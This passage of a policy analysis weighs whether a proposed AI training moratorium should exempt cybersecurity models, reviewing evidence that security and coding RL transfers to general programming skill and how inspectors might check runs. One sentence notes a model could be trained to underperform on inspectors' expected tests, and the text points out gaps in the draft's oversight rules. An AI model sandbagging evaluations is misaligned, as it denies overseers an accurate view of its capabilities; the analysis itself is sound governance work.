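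Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, add that defenders need cheaper models as well as stronger ones. They estimate that Claude Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which makes it too expensive for many organizations to use widely. They recommend that the US government consider open-source tools, including the AI Cyber Challenge systems, for finding and fixing flaws in its own software. A moratorium would leave the small models and the contest systems largely unaffected, so defenders could pursue much of this agenda without an exemption.

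They also warn that a restricted model becomes a valuable target for thieves. Under a conditional exemption, each vetted organization would give attackers another possible way to gain access to it.

### Why moratorium supporters might refuse

Supporters of a moratorium can reply that a halt is a defensive measure. Scher and colleagues present it as an effective way to limit misuse of powerful AI, including large-scale cyberattacks. If writing exploits depends more on the base model than finding bugs does, stopping new base models would hold back attackers more than defenders, who could use the pause to work through their backlog of unpatched flaws.

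They would also be wary of exempting a skill so close to programming. Models for the draft's other examples, such as self-driving cars, do little to help anyone build AI. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate much of AI development, controls on training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control how people use finished models.

This position accepts a real cost, because defenders might have to make do with existing models, scaffolds and human labor for years.

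### Whether security training would speed up general AI progress

An exemption could undermine the moratorium by allowing offensive systems strong enough to threaten the computers that verification depends on. It could also let developers make banned progress through training approved for security work, because training on long security tasks could make models better at programming and AI research.

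The best evidence of such transfer comes from ordinary programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks, and the model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete systems over several hours and includes some machine-learning engineering, it went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to solving 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests difficult command-line work, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%.

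Mehta and colleagues compared the model's attempts before and after training and concluded that it had mainly learned to finish its work. On one benchmark, half of the original model's failed attempts had passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After training, the model more often covered every requirement, protected existing functions and checked its own results.

Security training would probably reward the same habits. On the 1,000 tasks that involved changing a codebase, Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit for each passing test of the new feature, and no credit if the change broke something that had worked before. A developer training a model to write patches would use nearly the same reward, because a patch must remove the flaw and keep the program working.

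These results should be treated with caution because all three researchers work for Surge AI, which made the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark only once after training. None of the training was specifically about security. But their group had earlier trained a model on office work with no programming tasks, and the model's score on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Security work is much closer to programming than office work is, so training on it would very likely improve programming too.

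Training on bugs has a similar effect. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. The model earned the highest reward for planting bugs that it could repair only occasionally. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, even though those benchmarks describe bugs in plain language, which the training never did. It also did better than a model trained only to repair such bugs. The paper presents this training as a step toward superintelligent agents, which MIRI's draft is meant to prevent. The bugs were ordinary ones, not security flaws, but a developer could set up exploit and patch training in much the same way.

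Other evidence suggests that transfer has limits. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) cites research finding that training on a single coding task led to overfitting and did not carry over to programming in general. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that ordinary code training transfers poorly to security tasks, which suggests that the two skills differ more than they appear.

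Results from security models themselves are hard to interpret. Vijay and colleagues found signs that Antares had become better at general code search and tool use, but its training was not purely about security. Cisco also built a reasoning model from Foundation-Sec-8B. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised that model's score by 45.1 percentage points on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts. The training mixed security problems with mathematics and instruction-following, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from security. No published study has tested whether training only on long security tasks makes a model better at AI research.

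If transfer does occur, refusing an exemption would not prevent all of it. Mehta and colleagues trained a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token on 13,824 attempts of at most 262,144 tokens each. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is at most 9.3 × 10^20 FLOP. This estimate leaves out the extra computation that very long inputs require, but the run was probably still below 10^22 FLOP. If so, MIRI's draft would have allowed it without approval, whatever the tasks were about.

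The additional risk from an exemption therefore lies mostly in larger runs. A full exemption would carry the most risk, because it would allow new base models. A conditional exemption limited to post-training would carry less. The draft already lets its technical body request intermediate versions of a model and pause a run. Inspectors could check for transfer by testing those versions on programming and machine-learning tasks, and stop the run if general skill rose too far.

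The limit would be difficult to choose. Mehta and colleagues reported gains of 4.7 to 20 percentage points. If security training has similar effects, a strict limit would block many useful defensive models. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests it expected inspectors to use.

A well-funded program for security training would also be a likely place to discover new training methods. Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning could endanger the whole agreement with little warning. Their whitelist of approved techniques would help, but the draft applies it only to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, it would not cover an exempt run above 10^24 FLOP, where a new method could do the most damage. The exemption clause would have to extend the whitelist to those runs.
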